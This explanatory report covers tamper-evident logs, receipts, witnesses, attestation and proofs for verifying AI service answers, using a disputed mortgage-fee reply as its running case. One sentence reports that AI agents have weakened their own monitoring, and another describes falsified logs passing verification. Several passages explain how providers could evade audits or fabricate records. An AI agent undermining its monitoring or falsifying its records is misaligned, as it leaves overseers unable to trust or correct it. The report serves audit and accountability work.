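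The hash tree takes up a larger share of storage when entries are short. In Crosby and Wallach's test, the events took up 14.0 gigabytes and the tree another 13.6. The events were lines from the system logs of university servers, about 175 bytes each, and every hash in the tree came with 20 bytes of labels.

Crosby and Wallach ran their prototype on an ordinary desktop computer from 2007. They collected four million events from departmental servers and replayed them 20 times to reach 80 million. On one processor core, the prototype added 1,750 events a second, 15 times the average rate of the provider in the example. It signed a new top value after every event, and this signing took up 83.3 per cent of the processing time. With the signing done elsewhere, the rate rose to 10,500 events a second.

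The prototype produced 8,600 inclusion proofs a second for recent events held in memory, but only 32 a second for events chosen at random from the whole log, because it had to fetch them from a hard disk. The slower rate would be more than enough for an ombudsman with a few cases a week, but not for a service that let every user check every old conversation.

Newer systems are much faster. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) reports that its design for small networked devices handles more than 130,000 entries a second with a Merkle tree and uses less than 5 megabytes of memory for 100,000 records.

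Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their Agent Flight Recorder, which logs the actions of AI agents, on a single Apple computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. A program simulated an agent that made up to 10,000 tool calls, such as reading files, running commands and querying databases. They ran each measurement 30 times and compared plain logging with the full system, which groups events into batches of 100, builds a Merkle tree for each batch and prepares the tree's top value for publication.

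| | Plain logging | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per event | 20.3 microseconds | 47.6 microseconds |
| Storage per event | 272 bytes | 512 bytes |

The system adds about 27 microseconds per event compared with plain logging. The paper describes it as adding about 48, but that figure is the total time per event. Part of the extra storage comes from a more detailed record format. Events that completed a batch took far longer, up to about 30 milliseconds, mostly because the recorder had to sign the top value, which it could do in the background. Tool calls often take tens or hundreds of milliseconds, so a user would be unlikely to notice either delay.

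The simulated workload is a weakness of the test. Bindschaedler and colleagues also replayed five records of a real coding agent, and the full system added about 14 microseconds per event, but the records contained only 38 events in total. Neither test shows how the recorder would perform for a provider that receives requests at many data centres at once and has to log them in one agreed order.

### How often to publish

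Until someone outside the company has a copy of the top value, the operator can edit the entries below it, recompute the tree and publish the result undetected. In tests of the Agent Flight Recorder, neither the hash chain nor the Merkle tree could reveal a second version of the log, because each version was internally consistent. The recorder detected all ten forged versions once it compared them with values published earlier.

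A log operator usually publishes a signed tree head, a signed statement of the tree's top value, its size and the time. It could send tree heads to a regulator or, as Crosby and Wallach suggest, print them in a newspaper. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain, so that two companies in a dispute need not have agreed beforehand on whom to trust. They measured the computing charges for 100 publications on a test network and converted them into dollars using assumed fees. One publication would cost about $6.89 on the main Ethereum network and about a fifth of a cent on a cheaper network built on top of it. Applied to the provider's 10 million entries a day, their figures give the following costs:

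| Publication | Entries open to change, at most | Daily cost, main network | Daily cost, cheaper network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every minute | about 7,000 | about $9,900 | about $3.30 |
| Every hour | about 417,000 | about $165 | about 6 cents |
| Every day | 10 million | about $7 | less than 1 cent |

The resources needed to publish tree heads depend on how many are published, not on how many entries each covers, because every tree head is the same size.

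Daily publication would probably have been enough for the mortgage customer, because the bank had no reason to change her record until she complained, and by then the tree head had been public for months. It may not be enough when an agent sends a customer's savings to the wrong account, because staff might notice within minutes and could rewrite the record before that day's tree head is published. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, operators can adjust the interval, and the more often they expect break-ins, the more often the machine should send its entries to the trusted machine.

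Regular publication also helps date an entry. Suppose the log had 2,000 million entries on Monday evening and 2,010 million on Tuesday evening. If the customer's reply is entry number 2,004 million, the provider must have added it between those two publications, whatever time is written in the entry. It could not have written the entry eight months later and backdated it.

An operator can also publish late on purpose. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that someone outside has to watch for delays, and that entries stay unprotected while the blockchain is unavailable. Laurie and colleagues limit lateness with a maximum merge delay, the time within which a certificate log promises to add an accepted certificate to its tree and sign the new top value. The operator sets the length of this delay. The log must always be able to supply a signed top value, called a tree head, that is no older than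 the delay. If nothing new has arrived, it must sign the old value again with a fresh time, so an operator cannot excuse a missing tree head by saying there was nothing to report.

A log may sign new tree heads only at a limited rate. If the operator signed a new one for every request, each client would hold a unique value, which the operator could use to recognise that client later.

Certificate logs use receipts to cover the time before publication. When a log accepts a certificate, it immediately returns a signed and dated promise to include it within a set time. A provider could send the bank's customer a similar receipt with each reply. If the log had no matching entry by the deadline, she could use the receipt to show that the provider had broken its promise, even if the provider had removed the entry before publishing the next tree head.

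## Bringing in outside checks: the example of certificate transparency

Published tree heads and receipts are useful only if people outside the company keep and check them. Certificate transparency, which covers website certificates rather than conversations, has relied on such outsiders for more than a decade. It grew out of an attack in which a company's own logs turned out to be worthless as evidence.

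### The DigiNotar break-in

When a customer opens her bank's website, her browser has to check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The bank's server presents a certificate, which states that a particular public key belongs to the bank's domain name and is signed by a company called a certificate authority. In *Certificate Transparency*, a magazine article about the system he helped to design, Laurie points out that several hundred authorities can each vouch for any domain name. An attacker who breaks into one of them can therefore impersonate almost any website.

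In 2011 an intruder used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, to issue rogue certificates. According to *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the report of the official investigation, the intruder entered the company's network on 17 June and issued the first rogue certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar detected the break-in on 19 July, revoked the rogue certificates it knew of and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the attack. But it had missed a certificate for google.com, which someone used for weeks to intercept traffic meant for Google, until the certificate's contents appeared in public on 28 August. The attack reached roughly 300,000 users, almost all in Iran.

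The investigators identified 531 rogue certificates but could not rule out more. DigiNotar had generally kept its logs on the same servers the intruder had taken over, and there was evidence of tampering. Suspicious entries could still hint at what the intruder had done, but investigators could not assume that nothing had happened just because they found none. DigiNotar went bankrupt in September. One of its certificates had supported Dutch government services, and Laurie recalls that withdrawing that certificate stopped people in the Netherlands from buying and selling cars.

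Google knew which certificates it had ordered, so it could have recognised the fake at once, but it had no way to see what DigiNotar had issued in its name. Three months later, Google engineer Adam Langley described a remedy in *Certificate Transparency* (2011), a post on his blog ImperialViolet. He and Laurie had developed a plan in which certificates would go into a public log, browsers would check for proof that they had been logged, and domain owners would watch the log.

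### How certificate logs work

Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, turned the plan into a technical specification, RFC 6962. A certificate goes through these steps:

1. The authority submits the certificate, or a signed draft of it, to one or more logs.
2. The log's software checks that the certificate comes from a recognised authority and returns a signed promise to add it within the maximum merge delay.
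3. The website's server sends the promise to each visitor's browser together with the certificate.
4. The browser checks the signature on the promise and rejects a certificate that has no valid promise.
5. The log operator adds the certificate to its Merkle tree and signs a new tree head.
6. Monitors download every new entry, recompute the top value and look for certificates that the domain owner did not request.

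The logs do not stop an authority from issuing a rogue certificate. But if they had existed in 2011, the intruder would have had to put the google.com certificate in a public log before browsers would accept it. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling calculate in the 2021 version of the specification (RFC 9162) that, if the log works properly, a rogue certificate can be used for at most twice the merge delay before monitors can see it. With a delay of one day, Google could have found the certificate within two days.

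The designers first wanted to give browsers an inclusion proof instead of a promise. But a reliable log runs in several places, and all the copies have to agree on the order of entries before the operator can produce a proof. Laurie explains that this could take hours or days during an outage, and that certificate authorities found the delay unacceptable. A promise takes less than a millisecond to sign. Before issuing a receipt, an AI provider would have to store the record in more than one place, because it could not keep its promise if it lost the record.

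Browser makers made the system effective by requiring certificates to be logged. Chrome accepts only logged certificates, according to transparency.dev, so authorities have to log them. The site's undated count is more than 2 billion certificates logged since 2013, so today's total is at least that high. The provider behind the bank's assistant would log 2 billion answers in 200 days.

### Broken promises and broken logs

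A log operator can sign a promise to add a certificate to the log and then fail to add it. Most browsers check only the signature on the promise, according to Wikipedia's *Signed certificate timestamp*, so Google developed a separate way to check whether operators add the certificates as promised.

*Maximum Merge Delay*, a post to a mailing list on certificate policy, argues that neither RFC 6962 nor Chrome's rules clearly define what the promise requires. At a minimum, the operator has to sign a tree head that covers the certificate in time, but it may also have to make that tree head public. An AI provider that issues receipts should settle this in advance.

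According to Wikipedia, some certificate logs have published inconsistent lists of the authorities they accept. A better-documented failure occurred in mid-2021 in Yeti 2022, a log run by the certificate authority DigiCert. Andrew Ayer, who runs a monitoring service, reported that the log's entries no longer produced the top value DigiCert had signed. A single bit in the hash of one entry had flipped, probably because of a hardware fault. Monitoring revealed the error because monitors recompute the top value from the entries themselves. DigiCert could not correct the hash, because the corrected tree would have contradicted a top value it had already signed. It stopped adding certificates to the log and opened a replacement.

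### Split views, gossip and witnesses

A dishonest operator can pass all these checks by keeping two versions of the log. Suppose it is working with the holder of a rogue certificate for google.com. It shows the victims a tree that contains the certificate, and shows Google a tree of the same size with a harmless certificate in its place. Each version has valid signatures and proofs. This is called a split view, and people can discover it only by comparing the signed tree heads they received. Two heads with the same size but different top values prove that the operator cheated. If the sizes differ, the operator cannot supply a consistency proof between the two trees.

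In 2013 Laurie, Langley and Kasper expected browsers and monitors to exchange tree heads, a practice known as gossip, and wrote that split views would be "promptly and publicly detectable". Laurie later sketched a scheme in which a browser, whenever it connected to a website, would give the site a few items it had received from logs and receive a few left by other visitors. A user shown the false version of a log would then carry the evidence to the next honest website they visited.

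Gossip also carries a privacy risk, because an operator could track readers by signing the same tree head differently for each of them. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling recommended signature methods that always produce the same signature for the same data. But they did not define gossip, which they left to research, and they concluded that "it is necessary to treat each log as a trusted third party", although RFC 6962 had described the logs as untrusted.

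Witnesses make the comparison before anyone relies on a tree head. The operator sends each new tree head to several independent witnesses, along with a consistency proof linking it to the last one they signed. A witness countersigns only if the proof is valid, and readers accept only tree heads with enough countersignatures. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026), a proposal for recording what AI agents do, traces the idea to a 2016 paper by Syta and colleagues.

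The number of countersignatures readers require determines how many witnesses must be dishonest for the operator to get two conflicting versions accepted. If there are n witnesses and readers require k countersignatures, any two accepted tree heads share at least 2k − n witnesses. If readers require three countersignatures from five witnesses, the two tree heads share at least one witness (2 × 3 − 5 = 1), so the operator needs one dishonest witness. If readers require four, the operator needs three. If they require two, it needs none, because it can show one version to two honest witnesses and a different version to two others.

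A witness only has to store one tree head per log and never needs to read the entries, so the bank's customer could benefit from witnesses without their seeing her conversation. But a witness would not detect a false or missing entry. Witnesses would also have missed the fault in Yeti 2022, because every later tree contained the same wrong hash and the consistency proofs would have been valid.

Neither RFC 6962 nor RFC 9162 requires certificate logs to use witnesses. Some newer logs do use them, and Figuera gives the example of Sigstore Rekor, a public log for software signatures. Certificate transparency relies more on using several logs, so that an attacker would have to control the certificate authority and every log that signed a promise. Laurie proposed at least two logs per certificate, and five for certificates valid for more than 39 months. According to Wikipedia, Apple and Google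 also keep their own lists of trusted logs, and an operator that misbehaves risks removal.

### Would the same system work for AI answers?

Websites show their certificates to every visitor, so publishing them reveals little, but the customer's questions about her mortgage are private. A provider could instead publish hashes of its log entries, salted with a secret random value so that outsiders cannot test guesses against them. Outsiders could check that the provider only adds to the log, but they could not judge whether any entry was true. Someone like Ayer could not have found the flipped bit in such a log, because finding it requires the original text of that entry.

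Even certificate logs expose information that website owners would rather keep private. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling warn that anyone can search the logs for host names that would otherwise be hard to discover, and that a name may reveal which software a service uses and so help an attacker. A bank preparing a takeover might give the project its own web address, forgetting that the certificate will make the address public. An inference log could also be revealing, even if it contained no text. If it listed entries by deployer, a rival could see how heavily the bank's assistant was used, and a journalist could see when use jumped after bad news.

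Looking up an entry also reveals information. A browser that asks a log for an inclusion proof reveals to the log's operator which website its user has visited. Similarly, if the ombudsman requested the proof for a single record, the provider would learn which answer was in dispute. The preferred method in RFC 9162 is for the website to supply the proof itself, and RFC 6962 suggests requesting proofs for a batch of certificates from around the same time. The ombudsman could request every proof from a ten-minute period, which would cover about 70,000 answers at the provider's average rate.

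Enforcement would be harder to copy than the cryptography. A browser maker has no stake in any particular certificate, and its browser can reject an unlogged one before the user sees the page. The bank's customer uses the bank's own app, so the bank would have to program the app to reject the bank's own unlogged answers. AI has no equivalent of the browser, an independent client that most people use and that rejects answers without a receipt. Such a client would also have to check for the receipt before showing the answer, because the customer can act on an answer even if it wasn't logged.

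The bank is in a better position to insist on a receipt. Its software could discard any answer from the provider that lacked a valid one, and a regulator could require all banks to do this. That would protect the bank against gaps in the provider's log, but it would not protect the customer if the bank and the provider both preferred to have no record.

It is also unclear who would watch the log. Google knows which certificates it has requested, so any other certificate for google.com is suspicious, and it has a strong commercial reason to look for them. A consumer body reading a list of hashes would have nothing to compare them with. The customer knows what the assistant told her, but she had no reason to check the log until the bank charged her a fee eight months later. Her app could check each receipt automatically, but here too she would depend on the bank's software. An independent program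 on her own device could save the text of each answer and check that its hash was in the log. This would protect the records of everyone who installed it, but nobody would check the rest.

Anyone who comes across an unlogged certificate can submit it to a log, but only the bank and the provider handle all of the assistant's conversations, and each customer has at most her own. So although receipts, published tree heads and witnesses would work much as they do for certificates, public monitoring and enforcement by browsers have no ready equivalent.

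### SCITT, a general architecture

In June 2026 the body that develops internet standards published a general design for such logs as RFC 9943, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues. They call the design SCITT (supply chain integrity, transparency and trust) and wrote it mainly for software, for example to record who tested a program and what they found. They treat certificate transparency as a special case.

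An issuer signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service, which runs the log. The service checks the signature and applies its registration policy, the rules for what it accepts. It then adds the statement to the log and returns a receipt. Anyone who trusts the service's key can check the receipt later without contacting the service. The policy must also be in the log, so an auditor can see which rules applied on a given day.

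A SCITT receipt is stronger than the promise from a certificate log because the service must register the statement before it releases the receipt, and the receipt must be able to carry an inclusion proof. The issuer may therefore have to wait for the receipt. For large or sensitive material, the issuer can sign a hash and keep the content, so a bank could register an answer without sending anyone the text. Microsoft already runs a ledger for signed software, with receipts that follow the SCITT standard.

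Birkholz and colleagues require that everyone with access to a service see the same sequence of statements, but they leave open how the service ensures this. It could use special hardware, agreement among several computers or cryptographic evidence, and it doesn't have to use witnesses. They also acknowledge that an issuer can register false statements or withhold some of them. They advise rejecting any statement that lacks a receipt from a trusted service, which again depends on readers being willing to reject it.

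### Giving the log to a custodian

*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) applies this design to AI agents. The company that operates the agent signs the records, and an independent "evidence custodian" keeps the log. The custodian must have no financial or operational interest in what the agent does. The proposal is an individual draft from April 2026, not a standard, and it expires on 15 October 2026.

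| Role in SCITT | Website certificates | Emirdag's profile | In the bank's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Certificate authority | Agent operator | The bank |
| Signed statement | Certificate | Record of one action | Record of an early repayment |
| Transparency service | Certificate log | Evidence custodian | An independent firm |
| Relying party | Browser | Auditor, regulator, insurer or counterparty | The ombudsman |

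The operator has to record every "material action", such as a payment, a change to a contract, access to regulated data or a decision that affects someone's rights or interests. If the bank's assistant made the early repayment itself, the bank would clearly have to record it. It is less clear whether a mistaken answer about the fee counts as a material action, and the bank would decide.

Each agent has its own hash chain with numbered records. The custodian rejects a record if its number is out of sequence, if it does not match the previous hash, or if the operator submits it more than 300 seconds after the stated time of capture. The bank therefore could not add a record dated eight months ago. Emirdag also presents a gap in the numbers as evidence that someone suppressed a record, but the bank would leave no gap if it omitted an action before numbering it.

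The chain also slows record-keeping, because the operator has to finish each record before starting the next one for the same agent. In one permitted arrangement, the custodian assigns the numbers and sends back each new hash. If that took 50 milliseconds, an agent could produce at most 20 records a second. The receipt's chain value fixes the record's position, but linking it to the current chain value takes the long proof that any hash chain needs. Emirdag nonetheless considers the receipt's chain value equivalent to an inclusion proof from a Merkle tree.

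The time and number on each record show how active an agent is, even if the custodian never reads the records. Emirdag recommends restricting access to these details as strictly as access to the content.

The protection depends on the custodian's independence and honesty. Emirdag acknowledges that if the bank and the custodian conspire, they can invent, suppress or alter records without being detected by anyone who relies only on the custodian's receipts. The draft specifies no witnesses. Adding them would make it harder for the two to rewrite the log later but would not stop them from agreeing on a false record at the start. The bank would probably choose and pay the custodian, much as companies pay their auditors, and a custodian that wants to keep its clients has a reason not to be too strict. Emirdag's company, VERIDIC, also has a commercial interest. It publishes the record format openly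 but keeps its log infrastructure proprietary, according to *Evidence Envelope Specification* (Emirdag, 2026).

Other drafts cover similar topics. One published through the IETF, the standards body behind SCITT, calls for records of refused and blocked actions and distinguishes between sending an instruction and observing its result. Figuera noted in May 2026 that the SCITT working group itself had no draft on agents' tool calls.

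### Receipts from the other side

In Figuera, the services that an agent contacts do the recording. Suppose the bank's agent asks a separate payments company to transfer money. The payments company signs a receipt containing hashes of the request and the result, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log with witnesses. The agent's access token contains the owner's public key, protected by a signature, so the agent cannot substitute another key. The owner later finds the receipts by searching the log for a hash of the token.

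This lets a public log hold private records, and the agent's operator cannot forge them without the payments company's key. But services have to take part, and Figuera concedes that none of them has a reason to do so today. A service could also collude with the operator, and an agent that contacts no outside service leaves no receipts. The assistant's answer about the repayment fee would have no receipt, because only the bank and its provider handled it before it reached the customer.

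## Checking that the record is complete and true

Witnesses can confirm that the provider's log only grows, and an auditor can match attempts to outcomes. Neither check would reveal that the provider never logged the mortgage customer's conversation, or logged a warning the assistant never gave. To find a missing or false entry, an investigator needs evidence that the provider doesn't control.

Zhao illustrates this with an invented case. A firm's AI agent e-mails documents to outsiders and keeps a signed, hash-chained log. The log passes verification and lists three e-mails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway, which every outgoing e-mail must pass through, recorded four. An auditor should compare such logs in both directions, because an e-mail that appears only in the gateway's log suggests an omission, and one that appears only in the agent's log may be made up. The comparison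 reveals the fourth e-mail but not why it is missing from the agent's log. The agent may have sent it by another route, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account.

In a test by Dai and colleagues, a falsified log passed verification 28 times. A second log, kept outside the harness, exposed all 28 falsifications. OpenAI has disclosed that agents have weakened their own monitoring, so the log has to be kept where they cannot reach it.

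Two incomplete logs can also be used to estimate how many actions are in neither. Suppose one log contains 900 of an agent's actions, another contains 800, and 720 appear in both. The second log has 80 per cent of the actions in the first, so if losses are random, it probably has 80 per cent of all actions, and the total is about 1,000. Together the logs contain 980, so about 20 are missing from both. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) tested this approach. When the logs used the same identifier for each action, the estimated range contained the true number about 95 per cent of the time. When the chance of losing a record depended on the action, this fell to 19 per cent. Someone who wants to hide a particular action would delete it from both logs, so the method is better suited to estimating accidental losses than deliberate deletions.

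### Receipts held by users

If the provider sent a signed receipt with each reply, the customer could prove that the provider had left a record out of its log. If the receipt also contained a hash of the text, her device could detect a false entry immediately by hashing the reply it received and comparing the two values.

An auditor can use receipts to check the whole log. Suppose the provider omits 0.1 per cent of its records at random, or 10,000 of the 10 million it should write each day. The auditor collects receipts from 3,000 randomly chosen users and asks for an inclusion proof for each. The probability of finding at least one gap is:

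1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The auditor has to draw the sample from users' receipts, because a sample from the log would contain only records that exist.

Random checks are unlikely to catch a single deliberate omission. If the provider leaves only the customer's conversation out of the record, 3,000 checks of that day's receipts have a 0.03 per cent chance of including hers. The auditor would have to check 9.5 million receipts to raise the chance to 95 per cent. The customer needs to check only her own receipt, but she has to keep it and the exact text for eight months.

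The provider could also withhold a receipt, but it would have to decide to do so when it sends the reply, and it usually can't predict which answers will cause trouble months later. The exception is an answer that a safety filter immediately flags as harmful, because the provider then knows it would rather not have a record of that answer.

Receipts don't show how the provider produced an answer. The provider could run a cheap model and log the name of an expensive one, and the customer's device would not detect the substitution.

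### Receipts from the services an agent uses

When an agent acts through other companies' services, those companies can keep the second record, as in Figuera's scheme of encrypted receipts. Each receipt is 467 bytes and shows whether the service carried out the action, refused it or failed. In a test on a laptop, a service took about 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt, and at the measured speed an owner could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds. These times leave out network delays because the test used a simulated log on the same machine.

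If the bank's agent made a transfer and erased it from its own log, the payments company's receipt would reveal it, but only if the owner could find the receipt. An inclusion proof shows only that a particular receipt is in the log, so an operator with twenty matching receipts could return only ten, and all ten would pass every check. The current version of the scheme doesn't guarantee completeness, but Figuera suggests three remedies. The operator could sign a statement that its answer is complete for a log of a given size, the owner could download the entire log and search it, or services could send each receipt to several logs.

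A payments company that colluded with the operator could also sign a receipt for a transfer that never happened. Figuera assumes that at least one service an agent contacts is honest, and notes that a receipt is suspicious if no other service can corroborate it, because a real action often involves several.

### Attestation step by step

Neither the customer nor a payments company can see which model or system prompt the provider used. A trusted execution environment (TEE) can provide evidence of this. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, designed such a system for a public agency that uses a model to help score grant proposals. The agency keeps its scoring rubric secret so that applicants can't write their proposals to please the model. But a rejected applicant may want evidence that the agency used the declared model and rubric.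 The system works as follows:

1. Software outside the TEE hashes the applicant's file, removes hidden text and other invisible content, and hashes the cleaned version.
2. The processor starts the TEE and computes a measurement, a hash that covers the program, the model, the rubric and the prompt template.
3. The processor signs the measurement together with the time and a fresh random number from an independent verifier. The signing key can be traced to the chip's manufacturer.
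4. The verifier checks the signature and the random number, which rules out an old report. It then compares the measurement with a public list of approved versions.
5. The model scores the cleaned proposal inside the TEE. The program hashes the full input and output and signs the results with a key it created for this session, which the attestation report certifies.
6. The agency enters the signed bundle in an append-only log.

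If the applicant appeals, an auditor can check that the hashes match the original file and the score, and that the agency had approved the software. The applicant doesn't have to see the model or the rubric. The auditor also has to check the cleaning, because it happens outside the TEE and could have removed a paragraph that would have helped the applicant. Bicakci recommends that someone other than the agency maintain the list of approved versions. Attestation can show that the declared software produced the score, but not that the score was fair.

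Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, already uses a public list of this kind. Apple publishes measurements of its server software in an append-only log, and a device sends requests only to servers that attest to running software in the log. The log does not record users' requests.

In the mortgage case, a signature from inside a TEE could show which model and system prompt produced the reply. The provider could still send the customer's question to an ordinary server, or discard the signed record after it left the TEE. As with receipts, her app would have to reject replies that came without a valid signature.

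Anyone who relies on attestation must also trust the chip. Known attacks infer secrets from the timing of memory access or from power consumption, and according to Bicakci, chip makers' updates only partly prevent them. Firmware flaws are another risk. An attacker who obtained an attestation key could sign reports for software that never ran. These risks are greater when the suspect is the provider, which may have physical access to the machine for as long as it likes. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, adds that attestation limits a provider to certain chips and rules out others, such as Google's TPUs. *IMMACULATE* puts the slowdown on Nvidia's H100 chips at about 20 per cent.

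### Recomputing an answer

A checker who has the model can run the same request again and compare the results. The results will rarely be identical, because processors round numbers in different orders, and a tiny difference can change a word and everything after it. In *TOPLOC*, Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) instead compared the model's internal values and found that the large ones were more stable. After every 32 tokens (the short pieces of text that models produce one at a time), their method encodes the 128 largest values from the model's last layer in a fingerprint of 258 bytes. The provider in the bank's case would need about 26 gigabytes a day to store the fingerprints for 10 million answers of 300 tokens each.

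The checker feeds the finished text through the model in one pass, which can be up to 100 times faster than writing it, and compares the resulting values with the fingerprint. In tests on 2,000 prompts, the method distinguished four open models without error. It also detected altered system prompts, including one that made the model advertise a vitamin supplement. But Ong and colleagues set the thresholds using error statistics from their own experiments, so the error rate could be higher elsewhere. The margin between a model running at 16-bit precision and a cheaper 8-bit version was also small.

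A more serious weakness is that the fingerprints show only that a text is consistent with the model's calculations, not that the model wrote it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* explains that a provider could write any text, run it through the model afterwards and compute valid fingerprints. The provider could have used this method on the day of the customer's question to log an invented warning about the fee.

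*DiFR* (2025) narrows this gap by also checking how each token was selected. Selection is partly random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the checker uses the provider's seed, over 98 per cent of tokens match exactly, and where they differ there are usually only two or three alternatives. The method could tell a 4-bit version of a model from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. An invented passage would probably differ from the model's output in many places. The provider has to fix the seed before it sees the question, or it could try many seeds and log the answer it liked best.

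All these methods require the checker to have the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the full prompt. A regulator might obtain both under a confidentiality agreement, but Song notes that an ordinary customer of a closed model never has them.

### Random audits

*IMMACULATE* lets an auditor test whether a provider is using the model it committed to. With each reply, the provider also commits to the scores the model gave to possible next tokens. The auditor sends questions that look like any other user's and identifies itself only after the reply arrives. The provider then has to repeat the calculation at full precision inside a TEE and report how far the committed scores differ from the result. Substituting a cheaper model produces larger differences than rounding does.

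A single audit often misses cheating. In tests, the method flagged 42 to 99 per cent of replies in which a smaller model had replaced the declared one, but only 1.3 to 10.3 per cent of replies from the same model at lower precision. Low detection rates can still be enough if the provider cheats often and many requests are audited. If the provider cheats on 10 per cent of requests and an audit has a 1 per cent chance of detecting a dishonest reply, each audited request has a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing the provider. About 3,000 audits then give a 95 per cent chance of catching it at least once.

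False alarms are the other risk. *IMMACULATE* puts their rate below one in 100,000 replies, but this extrapolates from tests on only thousands of replies, which produced no false alarms. The auditor would make 3,000 checks a day and reject the provider only if at least four replies looked suspicious. An honest provider would then have at most a one in ten million chance of being rejected each day. The cheating provider in the example would have at least a 30 per cent chance each day, and would almost certainly be rejected within a month. Recording the scores slowed the service by less than 1 per cent. Repeating a calculation took 400 to 900 times as long as the original, which is practical for a few thousand requests.

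The method assumes that the provider cheats to save money and does so on at least a tenth of requests. A provider that falsified a single record to win a dispute would almost certainly pass the audit. The customer could ask for an audit of her own reply, but only while the provider still had the scores. The scores need about a kilobyte per token, or 3 terabytes a day for 10 million replies of 300 tokens, so the provider would probably delete them long before eight months had passed.

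### Proofs of inference

With a zero-knowledge proof, a provider can show that the model it committed to produced a given output from a given input, without revealing the model. The checker doesn't have to trust a chip maker or repeat the calculation. But producing the proof takes a lot of computation.

*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can prove about 86 tokens a minute for Gemma 3, an open model from Google. Checking a proof takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. At that proving speed, a 300-token answer would take about three and a half minutes, and a provider would need about 24,000 such systems to prove 10 million answers a day. Spreading the work over several machines raised the speed to as much as 1,855 tokens a minute. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that DeepProve, tested on a model with only 270 million parameters, took 270 seconds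 for 64 tokens and 1,278 seconds for 1,024 tokens, so longer texts took less time per token.

Proving times are falling quickly. *Sable* (2026) reports times for a model of 32 billion parameters that work out at roughly 15 to 24 milliseconds per token. Adjusted for model size, that is 40 to 64 times faster than the older system zkLLM, though part of the gain comes from better hardware. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so they don't guarantee that the model stays secret. The company Attestable has announced a similar speed, 53 tokens a second, for a model of 31 billion parameters. But according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the company published no analysis that would let outsiders judge how secure the proofs are.

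A provider can also save work by proving only part of the calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to all of the model's internal values in a Merkle tree. The checker picks a random value in the output, confirms that it follows from the values that feed into it, then picks one of those and repeats the check back to the input. The method takes milliseconds instead of minutes. It can reveal that the provider used a substantially different model, but it doesn't prove that the answer is exactly right, and it exposes some of the model's internal values.

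Song notes that most full proofs cover a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, while providers run models with rounded decimals. The two versions sometimes choose different words, and then even an honest provider can't prove its answer. After the reply is sent, Song's design checks a random sample of the calculations the provider actually ran. One proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took about 450 seconds on a graphics processor.

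With the default settings, Song's checks accept a reply even if almost half of its tokens break the sampling rule. That is strict enough to catch a provider that saves money by running a cheaper model, but in the mortgage dispute, changing a single token to turn "no fee" into "a fee" could decide the case.

A full proof would detect that change, and the provider would have to produce one only for the disputed answer. To do so, it would need to have kept the model, the system prompt and the conversation. But the proof would show only that the model gives this answer to the logged question. It would still be valid if the provider had logged a different question from the one the customer asked, so she would need a receipt that covered both her question and the reply.

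### How close these methods are to use

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated 20 methods for governing the use of AI models, based partly on what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon had documented by 22 May 2026. Four of them bear directly on whether a record is true:

| Method | Readiness | Vendors that offer it | Against a state that deploys the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation from a TEE | Near-term: 2 to 3 years | One, in part | Partial |
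| Zero-knowledge proofs of inference | Needs research: 5 to 10 years | None | Inadequate |
| Hardware-backed certificate for each output | Needs research: 5 to 10 years | None | Inadequate |
| Signed tool calls and reasoning | Basic form available now | Two | Partial |

No provider sells a certificate that ties each output to its input, model and TEE. Anthropic and Google come closest by signing parts of a model's reasoning so that their own systems can recognise it when a customer sends it back. Outsiders cannot use these signatures to prove where an answer came from. Ansari considers attestation technology ready and blames the delay on vendors, which have not built it into the services customers use to access their models.

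The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the 20 and agreed on five. Ansari's estimate for zero-knowledge proofs may also be too cautious, since *Sable* and *FlashProve-Next* appeared two months after the ratings.

Ansari found 17 of the 20 methods inadequate against a state that deploys a model itself. The other three, attestation, signed tool calls and limits on request rates, gave only partial protection. Most of the methods depend on a cooperative platform, but a state can run the model on its own machines. It might also be able to compromise the keys used for attestations and signatures. People who used such a system could save its answers but might have no trustworthy signature to show that the copies were genuine.

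## Using the record to establish what happened

Ordinary AI services do not yet include proofs or attestations of what a model computed, so an investigator today has to work with logs, receipts and saved copies. Suppose the provider behind the bank's assistant ran a tamper-evident log, sent a signed tree head to the ombudsman every evening and gave the customer's app a receipt with each reply. The ombudsman could then investigate the answer about the repayment fee in six steps.

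### Investigating the answer about the fee

1. Preserve the evidence. The ombudsman tells the bank and the provider in writing to stop deleting anything connected with the conversation, including old system prompts, filter settings and salts. The customer exports the conversation and keeps her phone. The ombudsman hashes every file on arrival, so that nobody can later accuse its own staff of editing one.
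2. Obtain the entry. The receipt contains the record's number, so the provider can fetch that entry without searching the customer's other conversations. The bank supplies its own record of the exchange. The ombudsman should collect both before showing either company the other's version.
3. Check that the entry is in the log. If it is number 2,004 million and that evening's tree head covers 2,010 million entries, the inclusion proof contains about 30 hashes. The ombudsman has to use the tree head it received at the time, because the provider could have computed a new one last week.
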